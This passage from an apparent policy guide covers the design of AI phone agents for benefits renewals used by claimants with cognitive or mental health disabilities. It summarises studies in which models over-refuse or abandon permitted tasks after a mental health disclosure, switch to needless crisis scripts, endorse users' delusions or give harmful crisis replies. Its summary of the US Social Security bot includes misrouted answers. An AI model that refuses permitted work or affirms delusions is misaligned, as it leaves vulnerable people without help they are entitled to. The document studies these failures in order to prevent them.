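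The agency therefore can't close Denise's claim. It sends her a short message with the number it will ring from, then rings after four. Denise answers, the agent offers to accept payslips, and Carol helps her send them at the weekend. The renewal is a week late, but the agency has the correct figure. If nobody had answered, a caseworker would have tried to reach her another way, such as by letter or, with her earlier permission, by ringing Carol.

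Suppose instead that Denise and Carol talk to a caseworker, and Denise explains in her own words what she has to send, but she sends no payslips for three more weeks. The caseworker asks once more and finds no illness or other obstacle. The agency can now hold her payments, and it should tell her which payslips will restart them.

The agency should review the previous year's overpayment separately. The wage records are correct, so it did pay her too much. But her "yes" to the agent's leading question about income is weak evidence that she understood it and no evidence that she meant to deceive anyone, so the agency shouldn't add a penalty or open a fraud case. Whether it can recover the money depends on whether she had good cause for not reporting the change. The agency will find it hard to argue that she didn't, because it asked the question so badly.

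## Responding to mental illness and distress

Denise sounds calm on the phone even when she is confused, but other claimants mention a diagnosis, describe a plot against them, cry or threaten someone. An AI gatekeeper has to respond to that as well as to the renewal, and it should make separate decisions about the request and about safety. A man who says he wants to die may still need to submit payslips by Friday, and a woman with schizophrenia may only want to report a pay rise.

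### Four situations

A mental health crisis is different from a diagnosis. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) uses "crisis" for an acute state that may need urgent help, such as suicidal thoughts or a panic attack. A diagnosis describes a pattern of symptoms over time. A person may have a diagnosis and be well when they ring a benefits agency, or be in crisis without having a diagnosis.

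| Situation | What to do about the request | What to do about safety | What happens if the system confuses the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller mentions a stable condition ("I've got bipolar, and my hours have changed") | Carry on as normal | Nothing extra | The agent reads out a helpline number and never records the new hours |
| Delusional or disorganised talk contains a valid request | Pick out the request and complete it | Acknowledge the feeling without agreeing or arguing, and ask whether the caller is safe | The agent ignores a true report because the rest sounds false |
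| Acute distress ("I can't do this any more") | Save the answers and pause the deadline | Ask directly about danger and bring in a person | The agent keeps asking about income, or logs the call as a failure to cooperate |
| A threat ("I'm coming down there with a knife") | Keep the claim open for a caseworker to finish | Alert staff who can assess the danger and warn anyone at risk | The agency closes the claim as a punishment |

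The agent needs to act on a mention of a stable condition only if it comes with a request for a change.

A delusion is a firmly held false belief, often about being plotted against. Someone who has one can still be right about her rent and the date she moved. The agent should record those details and check them as it would check anyone's.

Threats are often hard to interpret. "I'll kill them if they stop my money again" may be a plan or an angry figure of speech. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that some people who describe violent thoughts are frightened of them, which can be a sign of anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A caller who says "I'm scared I'll hurt someone" is probably asking for help. Software shouldn't decide whether a statement is a plan, a figure of speech or a request for help. The legal defence of direct threat must rest on evidence about the particular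 person.

A single call can move through several of these situations, so the agent should reassess each time the caller speaks and not label the call in the first minute.

### Going along with a delusion or missing a crisis

An agent can respond too little or too agreeably, by accepting a delusion or carrying on as if nothing had happened when someone is in danger. It can also make the opposite error and overreact.

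Clinical guidance for psychosis recommends "non-collusive empathy". *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) explains this as acknowledging what the person is going through without agreeing with the belief, and steering the conversation towards coping, safety and professional support. For someone who believes there is a plot against them, this means saying "That sounds frightening" rather than "You were right to get away from them", which treats the plot as real.

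An agent can also add to a delusion by accident. The marking criteria in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) penalise a reply that sympathises with someone about being watched if the person never mentioned being watched. It is safest for the agent to sympathise only about things the caller has already mentioned.

Aquilina and colleagues measured how delusions affect models' replies. They created 30 simulated people based on 40 real cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions, and generated 4,200 conversations with six models. Each simulated person had two matching versions, one with a delusion and one without, and both became more distressed over 16 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to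 61%.

The smaller models also offered less help to people with delusions. When the simulated person mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others, OLMo 3 7B suggested outside support in 37% of turns without a delusion and 8% with one. Models asked to rate the person's distress before replying gave almost the same ratings with and without the delusion, so they could identify the distress but often failed to act on it. This matters to an agency that wants to run a small open model on its own servers to protect claimants' data.

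Longer conversations carry more risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit called SIM-VAIL, in which one model plays a vulnerable user and another scores the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The audit combined five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six aims, such as getting agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. It ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Scores were highest for psychosis and mania, and rose fastest for them as conversations went on. Simulated users who had the same aims but no vulnerability received less concerning replies.

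Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions usually did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. But *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals with chatbots, found no steady improvement in newer or larger models. The chatbots in SIM-VAIL are now old, so buyers should test the model they are getting.

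SIM-VAIL's scores don't measure how often ordinary callers would receive a harmful reply, because the simulated users were told to provoke one. The scoring also depends on judgement. Ratings by 27 clinicians correlated only moderately with the scoring model's (0.49), and even less with each other's (0.41).

In one of its experiments, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for all five turns they checked. The improvement is small, but an agency can get it with little effort by writing the agent's first response to an accusation in advance.

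Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested how models handle crises in single messages. They took 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets, about 40% of which described a crisis, and collected three replies to each from five models. The research team, which included psychologists and people with lived experience, designed a five-point scale, and GPT-4o mini used it to rate the 30,660 replies. The share rated harmful ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. Results were much worse for self-harm, where 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were rated harmful. All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The study provides little evidence about how models handle threats, because only 21 of the messages contained violent thoughts.

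Experts disagreed about where a crisis begins. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it as no crisis about half the time. An agency therefore can't expect everyone to agree with its software about what counts as a crisis. It can set a low threshold for asking one question about safety and a higher one for stopping the renewal.

### Dropping the task for a crisis script

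The opposite error is to abandon the caller's request because they mentioned a diagnosis or symptom. The agent switches to a crisis script, a prepared reply for someone in danger that usually expresses concern and gives a helpline number. If a claimant mentions bipolar disorder while reporting new work hours, the hours go unrecorded and the claimant learns not to mention the condition.

Models can suggest professional help at very mild signs of trouble. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, and gave them to eight models. The models referred users to professionals or helplines much more often when a message described a mild symptom, such as feeling jittery once that week without worrying about it, than when it described none. At higher severities the models differed greatly.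 Benson and colleagues don't treat referrals as inherently wrong. An unnecessary referral may do little harm in a conversation about feelings, but during a benefits renewal it can make a caller with a poor memory lose track of the question.

Outright refusals are now rare. Across the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6%, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and no other model refused any. Agents that carry out tasks may refuse more often. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of 176 harmless tasks. The figure was 38.1% when the user added a few lines about work and hobbies, and 46.0% when those lines ended with "I have a mental health condition." The tasks were harmless versions of malicious ones, which probably raised all three figures. The increase from 38.1% to 46.0% was not statistically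 significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment is weak evidence that a disclosure alone makes an agent abandon a task.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience refusals. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated example refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both close to the middle.

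In interviews, one man described telling a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice, and he began to worry about what the system might do with his information. Another user felt ashamed when a chatbot called a subject inappropriate. A professional said that a reply containing only a crisis number could feel to users as if the AI was "hanging up on them".

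Some users also feared the helpline. One said calling 988, the US crisis line, could lead to a police welfare check. The professionals still generally preferred that a chatbot refer people in crisis elsewhere rather than handle the crisis itself, because they thought its replies were too unpredictable. People in both groups wanted systems to find out more about what a person meant before refusing. The study was small and entirely American, and most of its example refusals came from online complaints, so it can't show how common these reactions are.

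### Writing a better crisis script

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested what helps a model respond well to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Eight models responded to roughly 3,250 social media posts about suicide or self-harm, drawn from three datasets. They answered each post with no added guidance, with labels describing its signs of risk, with a response protocol that clinicians helped develop, and with both the labels and the protocol. GPT-5 nano then checked each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving wrong information. Refusal included generic sympathy and referrals that didn't engage with what the person wrote.

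The table shows the results for two models on posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, as percentages of replies.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B: refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: replies with a fault | Gemini 3.8 Flash: refusals | Gemini 3.8 Flash: replies with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 12.9 | 55.5 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| The post and labels | 1.2 | 71.8 | 0.6 | 18.6 |
| The post and the protocol | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

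Labels made Llama refuse less often but give more faulty replies, while the protocol reduced both refusals and faulty replies. Across all eight models and three datasets, the protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Goel and colleagues also examined why models refuse these posts. In two small models, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests in general. Removing it almost eliminated explicit refusals of the posts about suicide, so the models seem to refuse a person in distress partly through the same process that blocks a dangerous request. But after the removal, faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons. Telling an agent never to refuse is therefore not enough, because it must also be able to respond appropriately.

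Aquilina and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about delusions. When the weaker models assessed distress before replying, they gave fewer harmful replies only if the person had no delusion. They agreed less with delusions when they first assessed whether the person was delusional and then worked out how to respond. But the delusion assessments were unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 62% of turns from distressed people without delusions as delusional, and OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns. These errors are another reason to keep guesses at a diagnosis out of a claimant's file.

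The clinicians' protocol has three levels. At the standard level, the model gives practical help and doesn't mention suicide or crisis services unless the post gives a reason to. At the elevated level, it asks about safety, mentions the crisis line and encourages the person to contact someone they trust. At the crisis level, it stops giving general advice and focuses on connecting the person with human help. At every level, the model must not promise confidentiality or claim to have alerted anyone.

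The crisis reply can run to about 150 words, which takes around a minute to read aloud. Many callers with a cognitive disability couldn't follow that, so a benefits agent should say one thing at a time:

1. "I'm going to stop the questions now. I've saved your answers."
2. "Are you thinking about ending your life?"
3. If the caller says yes or doesn't answer: "I'm getting a person to talk to you. I'll stay on the line until they answer."
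4. If the caller is in immediate danger: "Please ring 911 now", or the local equivalent.
5. "You won't lose your money because we stopped."

The last sentence has to be true, so the software must pause the deadline before the agent says it. Someone like Denise might say yes to the second question out of habit, so the agent should transfer anyone who says yes to a trained person, who can ask more open-ended questions about any plan and whether the caller has the means to carry it out. If staff may send emergency services without the caller's consent, the agent should say so before the transfer, because many people fear this.

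If the caller answers no and wants to continue, the agent can return to the renewal and offer to finish another day. Either way, somebody has to complete it, or the payments will stop and may cause another emergency.

### How far the results carry over to gatekeepers

These studies tested general-purpose chatbots and models, mostly in conversations about feelings. A renewal call is shorter and has a fixed purpose, which gives an agent less opportunity to build on a delusion. SIM-VAIL also tested models without the instructions and filters that an agency would add. A well-built gatekeeper would probably produce fewer harmful replies than these figures suggest.

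The results may understate the harm of an abandoned task. One of Tang's interviewees switched to another chatbot after a refusal, but a claimant can't switch to another benefits agency. Of these studies, only the experiment on agents that carry out tasks measured whether a practical request got done.

Goel's comparison probably applies best to AI gatekeepers, because it changed only the instructions and kept the posts the same. But it tested only posts about suicide or self-harm, so it doesn't show whether the protocol would keep an agent on task when a caller merely mentions schizophrenia. The studies also used text, whereas a phone agent has to deal with crying, shouting and faulty transcripts.

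Gatekeepers are also bad at monitoring people's mental health. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who gradually became psychotic. Each reply could seem harmless even though the whole conversation showed the decline. A benefits agent that speaks to a claimant once or twice a year would see far less, so the agency shouldn't suggest that it is monitoring anyone's mental health.

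### A caller who says the agency is poisoning her

In another invented call, Ruth, who is 58, rings the renewal line. "You lot have been putting poison in my flat," she says. "I had to get out. I'm at 14 Mill Lane now, since Sunday."

Her call combines an apparent delusion with a valid request. The studies give little direct guidance, because Aquilina and colleagues didn't test delusions of persecution. The agent also speaks for the organisation that Ruth accuses, so anything it says about the poison may sound like a confession or a cover-up. Three replies would go badly:

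| Reply | What happens |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry we did that. You were right to leave." | The agent confirms the belief, and the recording now contains an apparent admission |
| "Nobody is poisoning you. That's impossible." | Ruth argues or hangs up before the agent has her postcode |
| "It sounds as if you're in crisis. Please call 988. Goodbye." | The renewal letter goes to the old flat, Ruth doesn't reply and the agency closes her claim |

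The agent should save the address as soon as Ruth gives it, in case she hangs up. It then says, "That sounds frightening. Do you feel ill now?" Ruth says she had headaches in the flat but feels better since she left. The agent asks whether she feels safe at Mill Lane, and she says yes. The agent replies, "Good. I'll change your address. What's the postcode?"

The question about illness matters because carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler can cause headaches that clear up when a person leaves the building, and the agent can't rule that out over the phone. A caseworker should urgently report the possible danger, because someone else may be living in the flat.

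If Ruth asks the agent to admit that the agency is poisoning her, the agent should answer honestly, but only once: "The agency isn't poisoning you. I can hear that you're worried." It should then return to the address. Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists questioned such beliefs only cautiously, because a direct challenge can make the person defensive and damage trust.

The agent still has to confirm Ruth's identity, since fraudsters also change addresses, but with the same check it uses for everyone else. It should also ask how she wants to hear from the agency. Someone who thinks the agency is poisoning her may not open its letters, so she could miss the next deadline even though the address is correct.

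The agency records the new address and the date she moved in the address field, and keeps a separate note for the caseworker: "Caller said the agency put poison in her old flat. Had headaches there. Says she feels better and safe now." The note doesn't describe her as delusional or paranoid, because either label might lead other staff to dismiss whatever she reports next. Her accusation is also a complaint against the agency, so a person should read it.

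A few different words from Ruth would change what the agent has to do about safety. If she says she hasn't eaten or drunk anything since Sunday because everything tastes of poison, she is in danger even though she hasn't mentioned suicide, and the agent should bring in a person immediately. If she says she is coming to the office with petrol to make it stop, staff there need a warning. In both cases, the agency still updates her address.

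## Passing people to a human and working with supporters

Ruth's call goes well only if a caseworker reads the note about her headaches and can act on it that day. In 2025, many callers to the US Social Security Administration eventually reached a person who could not help them, according to benefits specialists who represent such callers.

### The Social Security phone lines

At local offices, the agency's AI system replaced numbered menus that one paralegal had found annoying but quick. The specialists whom Savin and colleagues interviewed between July and September 2025 said that the AI often misidentified why people were ringing. An attorney in the New York region explained that "if you can't tell the AI the right words", you can't get through to staff. Within a few weeks, many specialists had learned to repeat a keyword until the system put them through, but a claimant who rings once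 a year has little chance to learn this.

*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes a legal aid client who asked the Social Security bot whether the agency had processed her overpayment appeal. The bot gave her information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. It cut other clients off after it registered their questions as answered. Kristen Dama, a managing attorney at the legal aid group, said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. But many of her clients have cognitive or mental health problems, and she said they need a trained person to help them work out what to ask.

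Callers who got past the AI could still reach the wrong office. The phone system redirected calls from busy local offices to quieter ones, where staff could see only part of the caller's file. One attorney waited 45 minutes to an hour for one office and reached a different one, which told her to call the first office again, but the first office was taking no more calls that day. A specialist in the Seattle region said it had become easy to reach a human, but "they just can't help you." In August 2025 the agency gave local staff wider access to one another's files, though specialists later told the researchers that problems continued.

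Some specialists welcomed the new callbacks and estimated waiting times. The agency called the study "biased", according to Nextgov, and said its changes had improved service.

### What the waiting times leave out

The Social Security Administration (2026) reports that its average speed of answer on the national number fell to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. The average for the fiscal year was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The Social Security Administration (2025) has also called this the "average wait time", but it covers only callers' time on hold.

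*Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's own Office of the Inspector General, found that the published figures for the year to September 2025 were accurate and that service had improved. It also explained that anyone who accepts a callback when the system first offers it is counted as having waited zero minutes. If nine callers accept that first offer and a tenth holds for ten minutes, the average speed of answer is one minute, even if the other nine wait two hours for the phone to ring.

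| Measure | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on hold | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Calls abandoned while waiting for staff | 3.4 million | 911,000 |

Every measure improved, but about 72% of the calls staff handled that year were callbacks, so the seven-minute figure describes few people's experience. The agency stopped publishing callback waits in July 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the commissioner explained that he didn't want to discourage people from calling.

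A long callback wait is particularly hard on someone who may forget why they called, or whose supporter can stay only an hour. The system tries to reach a caller three times, then counts the call as abandoned. If staff don't get to a callback by the end of the day, the agency cancels it and the caller has to start again.

The waiting times also leave out people who give up. Callers abandoned about one in four of the 94 million calls to the national number that year, and another 3% got a busy signal. A later table from the Social Security Administration, for October 2025 to April 2026, lists 48.3 million calls and 36.0 million served, which leaves a quarter unserved. Local offices received 32.1 million calls and served 17.5 million, so 46% went unserved. (These are calls rather than people, and somebody who rings five times before getting through adds four to the unserved total.)

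The waiting times also don't show whether anyone solved the caller's problem. In the year the auditors examined, 87% of callers who answered a survey question said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. But the agency doesn't offer that survey to callers who deal only with the automated system, which handled 35 million calls, slightly more than staff did. If the client who heard about railroad pensions then hung up, the agency would probably count her as served.

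The agency's figures and the specialists' complaints can therefore both be accurate, because sending calls to whichever office is free shortens the wait even if nobody there can help. The interviews are limited too, because Savin and colleagues spoke to advocates, not claimants, and finished before the large improvements of 2026. To find out how well the system works now, the agency would have to measure whether callers got what they rang for.

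### Specifying a handover

Denise's agency currently makes a handover only when the claimant asks for one. It should instead require its agent to hand over when any of these things happens:

- The claimant asks for a person, in any words. No keyword is necessary, and the agent doesn't ask for a reason.
- The same question fails three times. The agent offers a change after the second failure, so the third shows that the change didn't help.
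- Four attempts fail during the call, even on different questions.
- Two answers that affect the payment conflict, and the claimant has no document to settle the matter.
- The claimant wants an accommodation that the agent can't arrange.
- Somebody may be in danger.
- The next step would stop, reduce or close the claim.

The agency should adjust these limits after testing too, but a limit of one is too low, because a cough on the line would send the caller to a caseworker, and a limit of eight is too high, because it would exhaust the callers who most need help.

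*What the caseworker receives.* The record should be short enough to read while the phone is ringing. For Denise, it might say:

> This is a renewal. She said she works 4 days a week, then said 3. She has no payslips to hand. It is confirmed that she lives alone. Carol joins calls after 4 pm. She needs to be asked one question at a time. The reply date is paused.

The caseworker can open the recording and transcript if necessary. The record contains no diagnosis and no score for mood or honesty. It separates confirmed answers from doubtful ones, so the caseworker doesn't read a doubtful answer back to Denise and get another yes.

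The caseworker must be able to open the whole file, correct it, accept payslips, agree to an accommodation, extend a deadline and stop a closure. If a decision needs a manager, the caseworker should find the manager and ring Denise back, so that she never has to ring another number and explain herself again. Social Security told its auditors that staff on the national number don't transfer callers to other employees, which makes it especially important that the first person a caller reaches can act.

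The agent stays on the line with Denise, the claimant, until a caseworker answers, so that she keeps her place. If nobody is free or the office is closed, the agent books a call at a time she chooses and sends her the time and the number that will appear on her phone. If the callback isn't completed, it moves to the front of the next day's queue. If Denise doesn't pick up, the agency tries again on another day and then uses another channel.

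The reply deadline pauses when one of the triggers occurs. It restarts only after a caseworker has spoken to Denise and sent her the new date. Otherwise the agency could deny her claim while she waits for help, as happened to the claimant in Berkeley who stopped a call to get his attorney. The log must also show when the agency called, which number it used and whether the call connected. One attorney told Savin and colleagues that lawyers in her organisation now spend time disputing whether Social Security made the calls it recorded, and reopening cases it closed because a client supposedly didn't answer.

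All of this takes staff time. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people renew, 15% need a handover and each handover takes 12 minutes, the agency needs 300 hours of caseworker time, or about eight weeks' work for one full-time employee. An agency can do the same calculation with its own figures before it decides how many staff the AI will replace.

### What a supporter may do

Many claimants will have someone with them when the caseworker rings. The proof an agency asks for should depend on what that supporter wants to do. Treating every helper as a possible fraudster will shut Carol out, but if the agency accepts anybody who says "I'm her sister", it will eventually give Denise's details to the wrong person.

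| Carol's role | What the agency needs | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| Helping on a call | Denise's agreement at the time | Explain questions, find payslips, remind Denise of things |
| Receiving information | Denise's recorded consent, with its limits and an end date | Get copies of letters, ask about progress |
| Managing the benefit | The agency's own appointment, such as a US representative payee or a British appointee | Receive the money and report changes |
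| Deciding under a power of attorney or court order | The document, which a caseworker checks | Make the decisions that the document covers |

These roles don't automatically carry over. In the United States, for example, a power of attorney doesn't entitle someone to manage another person's Social Security payments. A caseworker should check the proof once and enter the permissions in the file, so that the phone agent never has to interpret a legal document. Savin and colleagues recommend giving authorised representatives secure access to their clients' online accounts. Without it, a helper may use the claimant's password, and the agency can't tell who did what.

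The agent needs to check that Denise understands what she is agreeing to. If it asks "Is it all right if Carol speaks for you?", she will say yes no matter who is with her. It can instead ask "Who is with you?" and then "What do you want Carol to help with?" If Denise can't answer, a caseworker takes over.

The agent addresses its questions to Denise by name and gives her time to answer before inviting Carol to add anything. If Carol answers first, the agent thanks her and asks Denise an easier version of the question. The file records who gave each answer. Carol may well know Denise's hours better than Denise does, and the payslips can settle any disagreement about them. But whether to work on Saturdays is Denise's choice, so the agent needs her own answer.

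Supporters also know how to put questions to the person they support. For *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026), Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues interviewed 16 parents of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who were preparing to live more independently. The parents knew things that nobody had written down, such as when a second prompt would help and when to step back. Some repeated questions to make sure their son or daughter hadn't just chosen the last option. Tyshka and colleagues warn that this knowledge is often lost when someone else takes over the support. The agency could ask Carol what works and, if Denise agrees, save "Wait ten seconds, then offer two choices" in her accommodation record. The study included only parents, and their adult children might have described the same help differently.

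*Supported and substituted decisions.* Denise makes a supported decision herself, with help, while somebody else makes a substituted decision for her. The UN committee that monitors the disability convention said in 2014 that governments should replace substituted decision-making with support, but many countries have not fully done so. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others decide in a person's best interests if the person lacks the capacity to make that particular decision, but only after all practicable steps to help them make it have failed. A person may be able to choose where to live but unable to compare two pension plans.

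An AI agent shouldn't judge anyone's capacity to make decisions. Silence or a muddled answer on the phone may only mean the question was bad. If a claimant still can't decide after the agent has explained the choice in different ways, a caseworker has to find out what support would help and whether anybody has legal authority to decide for them.

*Control and exploitation.* Most supporters help, but some take the person's money. A man who claims to be helping his aunt may answer every question himself, redirect her letters to his address and ask the agency to pay her benefit into his account. Carol might also do most of the talking, but only because she is in a hurry. Software can't tell them apart from the sound of a call, so the agency should focus on the changes that let a supporter take control.

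Before changing a bank account, a postal address or a supporter's permissions, a caseworker calls the claimant on a number already on file and speaks to her alone. The caseworker explains that the agency does this for everyone, to avoid accusing the supporter or alerting an abuser. The agency also keeps sending letters to the claimant, even if a supporter gets copies, and lets her remove a supporter without telling that person first. Someone who can't use the phone alone may need a visit or an independent advocate. If the caseworker suspects abuse, they refer the case to the staff or public body responsible for protecting adults at risk.

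### Protection that helps one person and restricts another

An agency could avoid some of these problems by requiring every claimant with a cognitive disability to get a second person's approval, but Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* that such protection can become a barrier. They studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, all aged 60 or over, who used AI tools such as medical question-and-answer assistants and health apps. They interviewed 31 of them directly and learned about the other 14 from doctors and relatives who cared for them. Impairment was mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11.

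The tools limited what the AI would say, brought in relatives or doctors, led users through tasks step by step, discouraged long conversations and warned about risks. Many people valued these features. One man trusted an assistant more because it wouldn't diagnose his dizziness and told him to see a doctor. Doctors liked having a person accountable for the final decision.

Almost all the participants with mild impairment also described problems. A 60-year-old man wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the app required face recognition from a second person. Another man said he could decide some things himself, but the system kept prompting him to consult his family. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman complained that the protective features had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

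Among people with severe impairment, complaints almost disappeared. Caregivers described protective features as useful, since the person could follow a simple prompt while someone else checked the advice. The researchers interviewed people with mild or moderate impairment directly, but all the evidence about severe impairment comes from caregivers. One caregiver said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." That could mean she was content, or that she could no longer object. Meng and colleagues make the same point and warn against treating a lack of complaints as proof that a design works.

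The study covered health tools used by older people, so a benefits call with someone like Denise may differ. Its main finding is still a reason not to attach one level of protection to a diagnosis. Meng and colleagues suggest that systems could adjust their protection by watching for signs such as slow responses and frustration. A benefits agency that did this would be judging people's minds from a few phone calls. It would be better to follow another of their suggestions and let people say which decisions they want help with, and to base any compulsory check on what people could lose from the decision.

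### The right to take risks

Disability advocates call the underlying principle the "dignity of risk", a phrase from a 1972 essay by Robert Perske. Adults without disabilities take bad jobs and lend money to unreliable friends, and they sometimes learn from it. If others prevent a disabled adult from making such mistakes, they also take away her practice in making decisions and much of her adult life. They also hold her to a stricter standard, because other adults don't have to prove that a choice is wise before making it. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision doesn't in itself show that a person lacks capacity.

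The usual reply is that a risk has dignity only if the person knows she is taking it. When Denise says yes to a question she doesn't understand and ends up owing the agency money, she hasn't exercised her autonomy. An agency could also use "respecting her choice" as an excuse for leaving her without help. Some losses, such as the loss of a home, are too large to learn from. And an exploitative supporter, rather than Denise, may benefit from her "choice".

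This reply is convincing when a person doesn't understand a decision, but it justifies much less control than agencies may want. If Denise doesn't understand a risk, the agency should first explain it better. If the loss would be hard to reverse, the agency can delay the change and check it. Neither step gives Carol a veto. The hardest cases involve people who still can't understand the decision after real help. Someone with legal authority may have to decide for them, guided by what they want or used to want.

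Suppose Denise wants to work four extra hours on Saturdays. The agent tells her how much more she would earn and how much her benefit would fall, and sends her the figures. Carol thinks the extra shift will exhaust her. Denise can ask Carol for advice, but the agency records the new hours without asking Carol to approve them.

Suppose Denise asks the agency to pay her benefit into her new boyfriend's account. A caseworker phones, speaks to her alone and asks what would happen if she and her boyfriend split up. Denise says, "He'd have my money." The caseworker offers to keep the payments going to her own account and help her set up a regular transfer to him, which she could cancel. Denise prefers this. If she still wanted the original change, understood the risk and showed no sign of being pressured, the agency should treat her request as it would anyone else's.

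## Writing the accommodation rules into a specification

If the contract between Denise's agency and its supplier asks only for an agent that "makes reasonable accommodations for people with cognitive disabilities", the supplier can deliver the original agent and argue that it complies because the agent already transfers anyone who asks for a caseworker. A tester listening to Denise's call couldn't prove otherwise. The specification has to describe the agent's behaviour precisely enough that two people who hear the same call would agree on whether the agent complied.

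### Turning a duty into a rule

A testable rule has five parts:

1. *Trigger.* This is something a tester can find in the recording or the file. "The same question has failed twice" qualifies, but "the claimant is confused" requires a guess about her mind.
2. *Required behaviour.* This is what the agent does next, in order if the order matters.
3. *Forbidden behaviour.* This rules out the likely shortcut. An agent could offer Denise a written copy, as required, and then fill in last year's income anyway.
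4. *Limit.* This is where the rule stops, so that a change in how Denise reports her income doesn't become an exemption from reporting it.
5. *Override.* This names, by role, the person who may set the rule aside.

US public bodies, for example, owe disabled people effective communication. Nobody can measure that directly in a phone call, but a tester with a stopwatch can check a rule such as "If the claimant hasn't answered a question about dates or amounts after eight seconds, the agent says 'Take your time' and does not repeat the question." One duty can produce dozens of such rules, so the agency should start with the situations most likely to make somebody lose their benefit.

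### Six rules for the renewal

The numbers below are starting points for testing. "The list" means the changes the agent may make by itself: shorter questions, a written copy, a different call time, a second person on the call, photos of payslips, chat instead of phone, and three weeks to reply.

| Part | Rule 1: an informal request |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The claimant or a supporter asks, in any words, for a change in how the renewal works |
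| Required | Make the change immediately if it is on the list. Otherwise apply rule 6. Ask whether to do the same next time |
| Forbidden | Asking for a diagnosis, medical evidence or a form |
| Limit | The claimant still has to provide the information |
| Override | The claimant, who can cancel the change at any time |

The agent asks about next time because somebody who wants shorter questions on a bad phone line may not want them every year.

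| Part | Rule 2: repeated misunderstanding |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The same question fails twice, through silence, "don't know" or an answer that doesn't fit |
| Required | Shorten the question and offer one other way to answer. Hand over after a third failure, or after four failures in the whole call |
| Forbidden | Repeating the same words, telling the claimant she made a mistake, or filling the field with last year's answer |
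| Limit | Only questions that the renewal needs. The agent skips any others |
| Override | The claimant, if she says without prompting that she wants to carry on with the agent |

The words "without prompting" are there because of claimants like Denise, who say yes to most questions.

| Part | Rule 3: a supporter joins |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The claimant mentions that somebody is with her, or a second person speaks |
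| Required | Ask the claimant who it is and what she wants help with. Put each question to her first, and record who answered |
| Forbidden | Ending the call because another person is on the line, or recording the supporter's choice as the claimant's |
| Limit | The supporter can't change the bank account, postal address or permissions during the call |
| Override | A caseworker who has checked the supporter's legal authority |

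| Part | Rule 4: a missed deadline |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The reply date passes and the agency has nothing, or only part of what it needs |
| Required | Record "nothing received" or "incomplete". Keep the claim open, try another time of day and another channel, then send the case to a caseworker |
| Forbidden | Stopping, reducing or closing the claim automatically, or recording "refused" |
| Limit | The usual penalties apply once a caseworker finds that the claimant understood, had usable help and could have replied |
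| Override | A caseworker, with a written reason |

If a statute fixes the date when claims lapse, the first call has to come early enough for the caseworker to act before then.

| Part | Rule 5: distress |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The claimant mentions suicide, self-harm, violence or immediate danger, or says she can't go on |
| Required | Save the answers, pause the reply date and ask one direct question about safety. Unless she clearly answers that she is safe, bring in a trained person and stay on the line |
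| Forbidden | Ending the call, promising confidentiality, or scoring her voice for emotion |
| Limit | Mentioning a diagnosis is not a trigger |
| Override | The trained person, who decides what happens next. No manager may switch the rule off |

The agency should write a separate rule for its staff on warning people whom a caller threatens.

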